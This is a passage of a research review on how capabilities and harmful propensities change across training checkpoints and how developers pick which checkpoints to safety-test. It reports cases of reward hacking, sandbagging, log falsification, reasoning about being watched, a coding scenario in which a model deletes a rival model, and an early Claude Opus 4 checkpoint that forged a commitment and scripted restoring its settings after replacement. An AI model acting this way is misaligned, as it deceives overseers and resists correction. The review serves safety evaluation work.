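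The first model has much more to gain from reinforcement learning, because training can only reward correct answers that the model produces. GRPO scores each answer relative to others for the same problem, so a group of answers that are all right or all wrong provides no training signal. In groups of eight, the first model gives a mix of right and wrong answers 94% of the time, but the second never does, so GRPO can't improve the second model.

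Aphale and Liu, in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, express this as a formula. If a model solves a problem with probability p and the program samples g answers, the variance of the relative scores is

p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g

With eight answers, this is 0.18 when p is 0.3, 0.009 when p is 0.01, and zero when p is 0 or 1.

Aphale and Liu fine-tuned two coding models for 1.0 to 5.8 epochs and then applied GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. For the smaller one, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best pass@10 reached during reinforcement learning fell steadily with longer fine-tuning, from 0.806 to 0.481 averaged over three seeds. Checkpoints with a higher pass@1 before reinforcement learning tended to end up lower, so a developer who picked the top scorer could have picked the worst starting point. Aphale and Liu attribute this to entropy collapse,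 in which a model's answers become nearly all alike. They report the reversal only for the Qwen model.

*SignalReasoner* (2026) reports the same problem with a 3-billion-parameter model for the mathematics of wireless signals. During fine-tuning, validation loss fell to 0.684 and then gradually rose to about 0.71. Starting reinforcement learning from the final checkpoint gave noticeably lower accuracy than starting from an earlier one, so the team used an intermediate checkpoint.

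Developers can also change the fine-tuning itself. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* gives more weight to the steps in example solutions that the model is likely to reuse when it works alone. *TailSFT* (2026) emphasises the parts of the data that the model predicts poorly. Both report better results after reinforcement learning, although they seem to emphasise opposite kinds of data. It is still unclear which property of a fine-tuned model matters most.

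### An earlier robot checkpoint that overtook the final one

In the most detailed comparison, *Beyond Validation Loss*, Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) trained simulated robots to imitate demonstrations. They trained a separate model for each of five tasks, with 200 demonstrations per task, and one larger model on 65 other tasks. To measure pass@k, they let the robot try k times from the same starting position.

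Pass@k peaked earlier in training for larger k. On one task, every checkpoint was run 32 times from each of 500 starting positions. Late in training, the robot succeeded more reliably from some positions, but the number of positions from which it never succeeded also grew.

A hypothetical task with two starting positions shows how this affects the scores. If the robot succeeds 50% of the time from one position and 10% from the other, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@10 is 0.83. If training changes these rates to 60% and 0%, pass@1 is still 0.30, but pass@10 drops to 0.50.

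Sun and colleagues then compared each final checkpoint with an earlier one that had a similar pass@1 but a higher pass@k for large k. After the same amount of reinforcement learning, the earlier checkpoint reached a higher success rate. They repeated the comparison with a different kind of model and a method that updates all its weights, and the earlier checkpoint did better on four of five tasks. It was also a better starting point for fine-tuning the larger model on fixed demonstrations.

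In another experiment, each checkpoint made the same number of attempts. The researchers added its successful attempts to the original demonstrations and trained a new model on the combined set. These are the new models' scores:

| Task | Attempts made by | pass@1 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threading | Earlier checkpoint | 37.1% | 88.6% |
| Threading | Final checkpoint | 32.1% | 81.2% |
| Mug clean-up | Earlier checkpoint | 55.8% | 91.4% |
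| Mug clean-up | Final checkpoint | 50.2% | 86.6% |

A likely reason is that the earlier checkpoint succeeded from a wider range of positions, so its successes added more variety to the data.

A checkpoint with a high pass@k isn't always the best starting point, though. Sun and colleagues also tried a much earlier checkpoint, with broader coverage but a lower pass@1. It eventually came out ahead on some tasks, but only after a lot of reinforcement learning. They therefore warn against using pass@k to rank all checkpoints. It is more useful for choosing between checkpoints with similar pass@1.

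Testing a physical robot dozens of times from each position would be slow, so they also propose a rule that needs only recorded demonstrations. The model suggests many actions for each recorded situation, and the researchers measure how far each suggestion is from what the human did. The smaller errors show whether good actions are still within the model's reach (coverage), and the larger ones show how often it goes badly wrong (reliability). They rescale both measures so that 0 is the best value in the run and 1 the worst, then choose

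t* = argmin over t of max{coverage score(t), reliability score(t)}

This rule avoids a checkpoint that is very good on one measure and poor on the other. On a physical robot that pushed a T-shaped block, the rule selected epoch 46 of 200. That checkpoint scored 10 points higher than the final one on pass@1 and 20 points higher on pass@5. The test used only 20 starting positions, so a 20-point difference is four positions.

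These results may not apply to language model pretraining. Sun and colleagues attribute the late loss of coverage to overfitting. When they trained two models on separate sets of 200 demonstrations, the models' actions became more alike, then less alike as each model fitted its own set more closely. Large language models usually see far more varied data in pretraining and repeat less of it. The robot runs are closer to fine-tuning on a small dataset for many epochs.

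This kind of overfitting is also partly avoidable. When the researchers added computer-generated demonstrations, the final checkpoint kept its coverage and was often as good a starting point as the earlier checkpoint they had selected.

### Hidden differences between pretraining checkpoints

Wen and colleagues found large differences in potential between two pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3. They picked a checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens that scored consistently high on their tests of shallow pattern-matching and one at 4.9 trillion that scored consistently low, then gave both the same post-training.

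| Post-training | Test | 4.5 trillion tokens | 4.9 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GPQA (science questions) | 36.3% | 29.8% |
| General, including some safety examples | Resistance to prefilling attacks | 53% | 21% |

In a prefilling attack, someone writes the first few words of the model's reply so that the model appears to have already agreed to a harmful request. A model with only shallow safety training may then continue with the harmful answer.

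The two checkpoints were extremes, so a developer can't infer from the gaps how much two ordinary checkpoints would differ. The GPQA result is the weaker evidence, because the test has only a few hundred questions and guessing would score 25%. A 32-point gap in resistance to attack is much harder to explain as noise. Wen and colleagues also tested other checkpoints, including the final ones from pretraining and from the stage after it, and the 4.5-trillion-token checkpoint still did best on both measures. But later checkpoints improved on tasks like those in the post-training data, so a developer who tested only those tasks would have preferred them.

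Checkpoints that score alike after fine-tuning can still respond differently to further training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six branches from one partly pretrained model and gave each a different final 500 million tokens of pretraining, only 0.1% to 1% of the amount that came before. After identical supervised fine-tuning, the six models were within about one point of each other on instruction-following, refusals and capability. But further training, identical for all six, produced very different results, both with a method that learns from preferences and with reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers.

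Lu and colleagues call this hidden difference a "pretraining imprint" and recommend that developers report which data a checkpoint saw last. The six branches used different data by design, so neighbouring checkpoints from one run may differ less if the data mixture stays the same. Developers who change the mixture near the end of pretraining have more reason to worry about imprints.

### Measuring potential from the weights

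Researchers have also looked for signs of potential in the weights themselves. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers made 1,000 random changes to the weights of each of several Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and tested the results. They define solution density roughly as

density = share of random weight changes that raise the score by at least a chosen margin

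If the density were 2%, 100 random changes would have an 87% chance of including at least one that helps. Density was higher in larger and better models, and high enough that trying random changes and keeping the best worked as a form of post-training. However, changes that improved one task tended to make others worse.

A checkpoint with high density should in principle be easy to improve, because good solutions are close by. But the experiment compared finished models of different sizes, so it didn't test whether density can identify the best starting point within one training run.

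Munn and Wei designed a measure for exactly that purpose in *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints* (2024). They prefer checkpoints with a low "free energy" on the new task, which is approximately

free energy ≈ n · K + λ · log n

Here n is the number of examples of the new task, K is the checkpoint's error on that task, and λ measures the complexity of the solution around the checkpoint. λ is lower when a larger region of nearby weights works about equally well. If two checkpoints have the same K, the one with the lower λ is the better choice.

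When K and λ favour different checkpoints, the answer depends on the amount of new data, as these invented numbers show:

| Examples of the new task | Checkpoint X (K = 0.10, λ = 40) | Checkpoint Y (K = 0.15, λ = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 376 | 288 |
| 10,000 | 1,368 | 1,684 |

Y is the better starting point with 1,000 examples and X with 10,000, because the error term grows much faster than the complexity term.

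A developer may not know the new task when choosing a checkpoint, so Munn and Wei also propose a version that uses only pretraining data. Another weakness they acknowledge is that, in some networks, rescaling the weights changes the free energy without changing any output, so two models that behave identically could get different scores.

### Can a model have too much pretraining?

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that extra pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning, an effect it calls catastrophic overtraining. The researchers found this effect in models of several sizes and designs. They argue that extra pretraining makes the weights more fragile, so the same change to them does more damage. Their theory predicts the worst effects when the new task is very different from pretraining. In that case, limiting the changes made during fine-tuning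 may not prevent the decline.

Other evidence favours longer pretraining. Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, fine-tuned a series of checkpoints from OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model. They found that the model's scores on some tasks, including summarising news articles, never improved during pretraining, but that further pretraining could still bring gains that appeared only after fine-tuning. A flat score is therefore a poor reason to stop pretraining.

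*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) reports that, after fine-tuning on a dataset of conversations, later pretraining checkpoints were about as good at chat as the final one. Loss on conversations similar to the fine-tuning data kept falling with more pretraining, but loss on a different set of conversations levelled off or rose slightly. The choice of fine-tuning data also affected later checkpoints more than earlier ones.

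These findings can be compatible, since a model with more pretraining may learn a new task better and still lose more of what it knew before. But early and late checkpoints are hard to compare fairly. *EvoLM* (2025) compared complete pretraining runs of 20 and 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at the same points of a 160-billion-token run. The intermediate checkpoints did worse on both general tests and mathematics, probably because their learning rate had not yet come down. A comparison within one run therefore tends to favour the final checkpoint, which makes its wins weaker evidence for long pretraining and an earlier checkpoint's wins more impressive.

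If fragile weights are the problem, a developer may be able to fix them without returning to an earlier checkpoint. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* tests training methods that favour "flat" solutions, where small changes to the weights have little effect on the loss. In models with 20 to 150 million parameters, these methods reduced forgetting after post-training by up to 80%. A short extra phase of such training on an existing one-billion-parameter model reduced forgetting by 31% when the model was then trained on mathematics.

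### Trying the next stage on a small scale

The most direct way to estimate a checkpoint's potential is to give it a little of the training it will receive later. *No Second Run* (2026) describes this approach in the pretraining of a 30-billion-parameter model on 11.8 trillion tokens. Checkpoints ranked differently before and after post-training, so the developers judged them by short trial fine-tunes and by the best score across several testing procedures. Sometimes the ordinary scores seemed to have stalled while the scores after adaptation were still rising.

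Tests that take less compute may sometimes be enough. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) fine-tuned three base models identically to repair software, using 16.8 billion tokens each. Three tests run beforehand, including a version of pass@32, ranked the models in the same order as their scores after fine-tuning. But a random ranking of three models would be right one time in six. The models also came from different training runs, and checkpoints from one run are probably harder to tell apart.

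The main weakness of a trial fine-tune is that it can miss differences between checkpoints that appear only in later training. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, all six branches would have looked equally good after a trial fine-tune, and their differences appeared only in the next stage. A developer who plans to use reinforcement learning should therefore include a short round of it in the trial, even if that means testing fewer checkpoints.

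## How risky abilities and behaviours change across checkpoints

The few public results on how dangerous capabilities change during training show them growing or not tracking the general score, but show no clear peak. There is more evidence on harmful propensities, such as deceiving people or cheating on tests. Some of these grow in one stage of training and shrink in a later one, so an intermediate checkpoint can behave much worse than the released model.

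### Virus prediction in a genome model

The most detailed curves for a dangerous capability come from Evo 2, a model that learns to predict genetic sequences rather than language. Its developers had excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes from the pretraining data, to make the model less useful for designing pathogens. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter version further on virus sequences and evaluated it during that training with a set of tests called BioRiskEval.

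One test measures the model's perplexity on viral sequences. The other two measure how well its predictions correlate with laboratory results, one for how deadly influenza strains are to mice and the other for how mutations affect a virus. The correlation is 1 when predictions and results agree perfectly and near 0 when they are unrelated.

Perplexity fell sharply within 100 steps, but the model's ability to predict virulence barely improved. The best correlation started at 0.46 and was about 5% higher at step 200, or roughly 0.48. The test covered 332 influenza records, which gives a correlation of that size a standard error of about 0.04, so the model may not have improved. Anyone using perplexity as a stand-in for this ability would have thought the model was quickly becoming more dangerous, and would have underestimated the original model, which already had nearly all the ability the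 test could detect.

For mutations, the shape of the curve depended on the measuring method. The average correlation rose from 0.034 to 0.164 over 2,000 steps when it was based on the probabilities the model gave to mutated sequences. With a linear probe, which is a simple formula fitted to the numbers inside the model as it processes a sequence, the correlation was already 0.159 before any further training and hardly changed afterwards.

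Wei and colleagues conclude that the knowledge was in the model from the start, and that further training mostly brought it out in the model's own probabilities. That seems likely, but a probe also learns from the examples used to fit it. The same kind of probe still found some signal when they fitted it to a Llama language model that was not trained on genetic sequences. Evo 2 scored 53% higher than Llama on mutations and 77% higher on virulence, so Llama scored roughly 0.10 and 0.26. A good part of each probe score may therefore reflect little of what Evo 2 knows about viruses.

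None of these curves shows a dangerous ability peaking and then declining. Wei and colleagues also call the mutation correlations modest and say the model's current abilities are not easy to exploit for harm.

### Cyberattack tests on two checkpoints

Few results of this kind are public for language models. There seem to be hardly any for biology, and the best example for cyberattacks compares only two checkpoints.

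Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out long attacks on small simulated company networks where the attacker already has access. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model did significantly better on such attacks than earlier models. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of the same model. According to a news report, *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the newer checkpoint completed a 32-step attack called "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. It also completed "Cooling Tower", an attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that attack before.

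The difference on the first attack is weak evidence of improvement. If the two checkpoints were equally good, a gap of three or more successes would occur about a quarter of the time. The result on the second attack is more informative, because one success shows that a model can carry out the attack. But the earlier checkpoint's failure doesn't prove that it couldn't. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would fail ten times in a row 35% of the time.

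AISI concludes that later versions of one model can change its estimate of what the best models can do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that some published benchmark results came from an early internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was about as good at cyber tasks as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the version that outside partners received in April was much stronger. People who applied the early results to the model in use therefore underestimated it.

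Two checkpoints can show that an ability grew, but not whether it was higher at some point in between.

### Harmful code under two different rewards

A harmful propensity can grow or shrink depending on what the training rewards. *The Missing Half* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained by reinforcement learning on ordinary coding problems whose prompts also contained something that might lead the models to do harm. In one scenario, a developer named Bob complains that another team's new model will make his work worthless. The trained model solves its coding problem and slips in a command that deletes the other team's model.

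Zhang and colleagues tracked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over 60 training steps in one scenario, where the prompt explicitly told the model to leak sensitive data. When the reward depended only on whether the code worked, the share of harmful outputs dropped quickly and stayed low, but above zero. When they added a reward for following instructions, the share rose during training.

The decline was a side effect of the model's limited ability. When it wrote harmful code, it tended not to solve the problem, so the output failed the coding tests and earned little reward. A more capable model could do both, and the coding reward would then not discourage the harm. The increase is less surprising because the harmful action was one of the instructions. Neither trend shows any sign of a peak, but the experiment covers only one model and one scenario.

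In its main results, the study counts a scenario as risky if the model produced harmful code at any point in training. By this standard, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was risky in 74.4% of runs even when the prompt gave only background information and didn't suggest doing harm. This figure doesn't measure the risk of the final checkpoint, which could look much safer if harmful code became rare in other scenarios as quickly as it did under the coding reward.

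### Safety and task success in a household robot

A developer who selects a checkpoint by task success may get one that does the task less safely. In *SafeBranch*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to control a simulated household robot, which can finish a job but leave a hazard, such as a stove burner left on. Their main recipe started with supervised fine-tuning, then taught the model to prefer a safe action to an unsafe one in the same situation. They measured task success, which ignores safety, and safe success, which requires the robot to finish the task and meet every safety condition.

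The table shows both rates for the main recipe. The last column divides safe success by task success to show how safely the robot finishes tasks, regardless of how often it finishes them.

| Step | Task success | Safe success | Share of successes that were safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 59.4% | 28.1% | 47% |
| 50 | 58.1% | 16.1% | 28% |
| 70 | 55.2% | 13.8% | 25% |
| 90 | 63.3% | 10.0% | 16% |
| 110 | 51.7% | 13.8% | 27% |
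| 130 | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23% |
| 150 | 31.0% | 3.4% | 11% |

Selecting by safe success gives step 30, while selecting by task success gives step 90, where the safe success rate is about a third of the rate at step 30. However, the peak in task success is probably not real, because some checkpoints did not complete the evaluation on all 32 tasks. The task success rates at steps 30 and 90 match 19 successes out of 32 and 19 out of 30, so the number of successes was apparently the same.

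The decline in safety is more convincing, though still uncertain. Safe successes fell from 9 to 3 between those two steps, a drop of a little under two standard errors, and kept trending downward to step 150. Lee and colleagues used the same tasks to choose the best checkpoint and to report its score, so 28.1% is probably too high. They also trained with only one random seed. Step 30 was the first checkpoint they tested, so the curve can't show whether safety rose to a peak before it declined.

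A second run, which skipped the supervised stage, had the opposite order. Task success peaked at 68.8% at step 30, when safe success was only 3.1%. Safe success peaked at 25.0% at step 90, when task success was still 65.6%. Safety therefore does not always peak before ability.

In a third run, which used only supervised fine-tuning, the model at step 60 completed only 3 of the 32 tasks, all safely. A developer has to look at both the completion rate and the share of completions that were safe, because this checkpoint scores 100% on the second but completes too few tasks to be useful as a household robot.

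### Misalignment that appears after the task is learned

Fine-tuning on insecure code can cause emergent misalignment, and Wen and colleagues found that its effect varies between pretraining checkpoints. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied when the misalignment appears during fine-tuning.

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. At each checkpoint, the models completed sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and another model scored the completions. One model ended that sentence with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as misaligned if its completions were significantly worse than those of the same model trained on secure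 code.

Only two of the 12 models met this standard with both random seeds, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three more met it with one seed. In the seven runs that showed the effect, the last checkpoint without a significant difference came between steps 8 and 36 of 40. By that checkpoint, the models had learned 93% of the task on average.

Misalignment tends to rise late, when the task score has nearly levelled off. A developer who sees only that score would judge later checkpoints to be as good as earlier ones, or slightly better. But the timing can vary a lot even for one model. With Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without a significant difference in misalignment was step 24 with one seed, when the model had learned 97% of the task, and step 12 with the other, when it had learned 75%.

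Misalignment probably started somewhat earlier than these steps suggest, because a test with a limited number of completions can miss a small effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also suggests that misalignment starts gradually, with a model beginning to write insecure code slightly before it misbehaves more broadly. In that study, misalignment appeared in far fewer steps under supervised fine-tuning than under reinforcement learning, so a step count from one method is a poor guide to when misalignment will appear under the other.

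A rise or fall in a misalignment score may partly reflect a change in the form of the answers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) put models through repeated cycles of harmful and corrective fine-tuning. They reproduced emergent misalignment, but found that both it and its reversal depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. Models had seemed to recover quickly with corrective training, but most of this effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for response length. Internal changes that earlier work had linked to misalignment also did not consistently match the models' behaviour.

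### Reward hacking that disappears and returns

Reward hacking means earning a high reward through a loophole, for example by making a program exit before its tests can fail. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that models trained in the company's own coding environments became misaligned on unrelated tests when they learned to reward hack. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at AISI with four open models.

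In one version, they first fine-tuned the models on about 70,000 invented documents that described the hacks. This significantly raised the average misalignment score of two models before reinforcement learning began. Anthropic's study found no such increase at this stage, so the timing of misalignment seems to depend on the model or the training setup.

During reinforcement learning, both OLMo models used what they had learned from the documents and began to hack regularly. The resulting misalignment was much less consistent. The worst run of the 7-billion-parameter model had an average misalignment rate of 12.8% across six tests, but most of that came from one test of whether it would frame a colleague, where the rate was 65%. A comparison model, trained the same way but with no loopholes to exploit, also drifted slightly towards misalignment, so it is unclear how much of the increase came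 from hacking.

Golechha and colleagues published misalignment results for every checkpoint of only one run. For the others, they picked a checkpoint just after hacking peaked. This is a sensible way to look for side effects of hacking, but it can't show whether misalignment kept growing or faded afterwards.

Hacking did not always increase steadily. In several long runs, a model learned to hack, its reward fell almost to zero, and with further training it learned to hack again, more reliably than before. Golechha and colleagues show this pattern in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model but have no explanation for it. A developer who tested only during the collapse would have seen little hacking and could have wrongly concluded that the problem was gone.

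### Reasoning about being graded

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) studies how often a model reasons about who might be checking or scoring it, which the paper calls metagaming. In an impossible coding task, for example, the model reasoned about whether hidden tests would check its answer. Metagaming is harmless in itself, but a model that behaves well only when it expects to be checked may behave badly when it doesn't.

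Researchers tested checkpoints from part of the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3 model. This stage was meant to improve the model's capabilities and was completed before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. That share stayed at zero on capability tests, but metagaming, a broader category that includes these mentions, increased on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning does not explain this, because metagaming also increased in a test where the length of the reasoning stayed about the same.

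The change may have been in propensity more than capability. The model brought up the possibility of being tested more often, but when the researchers asked it directly whether an example came from a test or from real use, its answers did not become significantly more accurate over the same period.

More metagaming did not always mean more misaligned actions. In a test where the model could give a safety board false copies of its survey answers, it increasingly reasoned about oversight, but its rate of misaligned actions fluctuated with no significant net change. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, summarises a related July 2026 paper in *Scheming research*. The paper found that reinforcement learning on production models makes them seek reward more.

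After the capability stage, o3 went through further training before its release. The table compares a late checkpoint from the capability stage with the released model on three tests.

| Test | Metagaming: late checkpoint | Metagaming: released model | Misaligned actions: late checkpoint | Misaligned actions: released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log to avoid a penalty | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
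| Claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | Not given | Not given |
| Deliberately doing badly on a test | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

The log test shows the clearest rise and fall of any result in this section. Metagaming increased steadily during the capability stage, but both it and the misaligned actions had almost disappeared by release. An evaluator who saw only the released model would not have known that an earlier version falsified the log almost every time. The test pushes the model strongly towards a goal, so the 95.2% figure is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use. On the test of deliberate underperformance, by contrast, both measures were higher in the released model.

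Metagaming may also have declined less than it appeared to on the log test. OpenAI says it can't yet tell whether the model stopped considering how it would be graded or just stopped writing such thoughts down. Even during the capability stage, the model increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whoever might be grading it, and the researchers had to read many transcripts to notice. A search for the words that early checkpoints used would have missed some of the later metagaming.

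### An early version of Claude Opus 4

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, Apollo Research tested an early checkpoint for scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal against the wishes of the people in charge. In one extreme case, the checkpoint forged a legal commitment and wrote a script meant to restore its preferred settings after a replacement model took over. Apollo judged that the checkpoint was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way, but advised Anthropic against deploying it.

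Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* compares that checkpoint with the released model on seven tasks. In one version of the tasks, the prompt told the model to pursue a goal above everything else. The other version gave the goal without telling the model to put it first, except in one task, where it gave no goal.

| Prompt | Tasks with less scheming in the released model | Tasks with more | Overall change |
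|---|---|---|---|
| Strong pressure to pursue a goal | 4 | 3 | No significant change |
| No pressure, or no goal | 5 | 1 | Roughly halved |

The 95% intervals for the overall rates in the second row do not overlap, so the decline is unlikely to be due to chance. The released model showed no measurable scheming on four tasks, but its overall rate without pressure was still higher than any of Anthropic's Sonnet models'.

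The later training may have made Opus 4 less inclined to scheme but no less able to. Apollo originally meant the prompts with strong pressure to measure capability, assuming that a forceful instruction would override the model's inclinations. It now thinks those results reflect both capability and propensity, because a model that is able to scheme may choose not to, even under pressure. Apollo considers only the task with no goal a clean measure of propensity. That task tests whether the model deliberately does badly to avoid losing its abilities.

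Apollo also did not know how Anthropic had trained the early checkpoint. The comparison shows that scheming without pressure fell before release, but it can't show which part of training caused the drop, or whether the early checkpoint's rate was close to the highest in the run.

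## Which checkpoints are tested for safety

A developer's safety tests can understate how dangerous a model became during training. The argument has three premises:

1. The developer chooses a checkpoint by its general score.
2. A dangerous ability is strongest at some other checkpoint.
3. The developer runs safety tests only on the chosen checkpoint.

If all three premises are true, the test result is lower than the highest level the ability reached in the run, and the difference is that ability's shortfall. The conclusion follows from the premises, but some premises are better supported than others. Even if all three are true, the untested checkpoint can do harm only if someone uses it or builds on it.

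### How likely is a missed peak?

Any selection rule that ignores the dangerous ability can miss its peak, whether the developer picks the checkpoint with the best general score or, as is common, keeps the final one. The problem shrinks if the developer tests every candidate for danger and lets the results influence the choice.

It is much less certain that dangerous abilities peak at other checkpoints. The few public curves for dangerous capabilities mostly rise or stay flat during training, as they did when researchers trained the genome model Evo 2 on virus sequences. A developer who keeps and tests the final checkpoint of such a run has tested the most dangerous one. But if the developer goes back to an earlier checkpoint and leaves the later ones untested, it can still miss the peak of a capability that rises throughout the run.

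Harmful propensities provide better examples. On some tests, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4 both behaved much worse at an earlier checkpoint than at release.

A real difference between checkpoints may still not affect any decision. Suppose a developer adds stronger safeguards when a score reaches some threshold. Testing only the chosen checkpoint, t*, leads to a different decision from testing all of them only if

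a(t*) < threshold ≤ max over t of a(t)

where a(t) is the dangerous-ability score at checkpoint t. If the chosen checkpoint scores 60, the highest score in the run is 64 and the threshold is 80, the developer loses nothing by missing the peak. In the invented run at the start, the threshold lay between the chosen checkpoint's score and the highest one, so the missed peak did matter.

### What Anthropic tests

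Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes tests on several snapshots taken during training, as well as on the release candidate. (The two names refer to the same weights. Fable has stricter safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for vetted users.) Anthropic bases its risk assessment on the release candidate's capabilities and the trend leading up to it.

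Anthropic doesn't automatically use the highest score across snapshots. If an earlier snapshot scored higher than the release candidate, Anthropic would see this in the trend and decide how much weight to give the earlier score.

Using the highest score would be more cautious, but it would also cause more false alarms. Suppose ten snapshots each have a true score of 76 on a test with a threshold of 80, and each measured score has a standard error of 2 points. A single snapshot would reach the threshold by luck 2.3% of the time. If the errors were independent, at least one of the ten would do so 21% of the time. A developer could avoid most of the false alarms and keep most of the caution by retesting the top snapshot on new questions.

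Some of Anthropic's tests use a helpful-only model, a version trained to be useful but not to refuse harmful requests. A model that refuses a question about viruses scores nothing on it even if it knows the answer, so refusals can hide a capability. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic tested several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 with and without safety training, as well as the release candidate.

For Mythos 5.1, the experts who looked for ways to misuse the model in biology and chemistry generally worked with an earlier helpful-only snapshot. Anthropic also used that snapshot for the automated tests behind several of the scores on known biological weapons, but it ran the automated tests on novel weapons on the final snapshot. The card's summary contradicts this by attributing all the results in that part of the card to the final snapshot. The card's detailed account is more likely to be right, since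 it explains why Anthropic used the earlier one.

Differences between checkpoints could matter when a score is close to a threshold. On two long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, and Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. A slightly weaker checkpoint might not have passed 0.80 on the first task. That would have made little practical difference, because Anthropic already assumed that the model could help people make known weapons and applied the matching safeguards.

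The choice of snapshot matters more for novel weapons, where Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the threshold. One reason was that the model made poor judgements and mistakes that only an expert would catch, such as the overoptimistic plans and guessed figures for yields and doses seen in the experts' sessions. But Anthropic says some of these weaknesses may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version the experts used. If so, the tests could have made the released model look less capable than it is. The helpful-only version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks.

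Evaluators usually test helpful-only models to avoid underestimating danger, so this result is awkward. Testing both versions on at least some of the same tasks would show whether removing refusals also removes some ability.

Reporting the two versions' results separately also helps distinguish capability from propensity, because a refusal by the final model does not reveal what it could do. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the helpful-only version was well below the level needed to run an influence campaign by itself, and that the fully trained version refused to try. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called that result inconclusive because the test used simulated people as targets and may have become too easy.

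Comparing snapshots over time also requires keeping the test the same. Anthropic updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses, to support newer models' reasoning settings. Opus 5 scored higher than the older Mythos 5 on the old version (0.59 to 0.56) but lower on the new one (0.55 to 0.59). A developer who tests one snapshot before such a change and another after it could mistake the effect of the change for a gain or loss of ability.

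Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) again describes them as one underlying model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful changes in the opening section of the 5.2 card. In the 5.1 card, that section explains that results come from the final snapshot unless otherwise stated, so the same convention probably still applies.

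### What OpenAI tests, and when

OpenAI has moved some of its tests earlier in development. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI introduced alignment tests that can block the model from internal use, then restricted access for a period before more staff could use it as a coding agent. Testing only just before release could miss problems in versions that a company's own staff had been using for weeks.

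These alignment tests don't show whether a dangerous capability peaked earlier in the run. In an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI looked for an upper limit on capability by testing at the maximum reasoning effort. It ran safety tests, such as those for disallowed content, at the lowest setting to reflect most everyday use. Testing at maximum effort shows what one set of weights can do under favourable conditions, but not what other checkpoints can do.

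GPT-6.2 Astra was still changing while outside testers evaluated it shortly before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several variants that shared an underlying checkpoint but had different safeguards. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, received access on October 26 and reported its first findings four days later. It received updated launch candidates on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release.

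The most important change was in how often the variants refused requests. In one test, an agent is asked to help get dangerous genetic sequences past the screening that DNA manufacturers use. With the external biology filters turned off, the first variant refused only 2.1% of requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. The variants with full production safeguards refused every request throughout.

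Four variants scored about the same on the Virology Capabilities Test, between about 59% and 62%. SecureBio left refused questions out of these scores, so they measure what the model knew when it answered. Testing one variant would therefore have been a good guide to the others' virology knowledge, but a very poor guide to whether they would refuse to help.

### Carrying results over from a near-final checkpoint

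Human experts can take weeks to test a model, and the developer may keep improving it during that time. The developer then has to decide whether results from a near-final checkpoint also apply to the released one.

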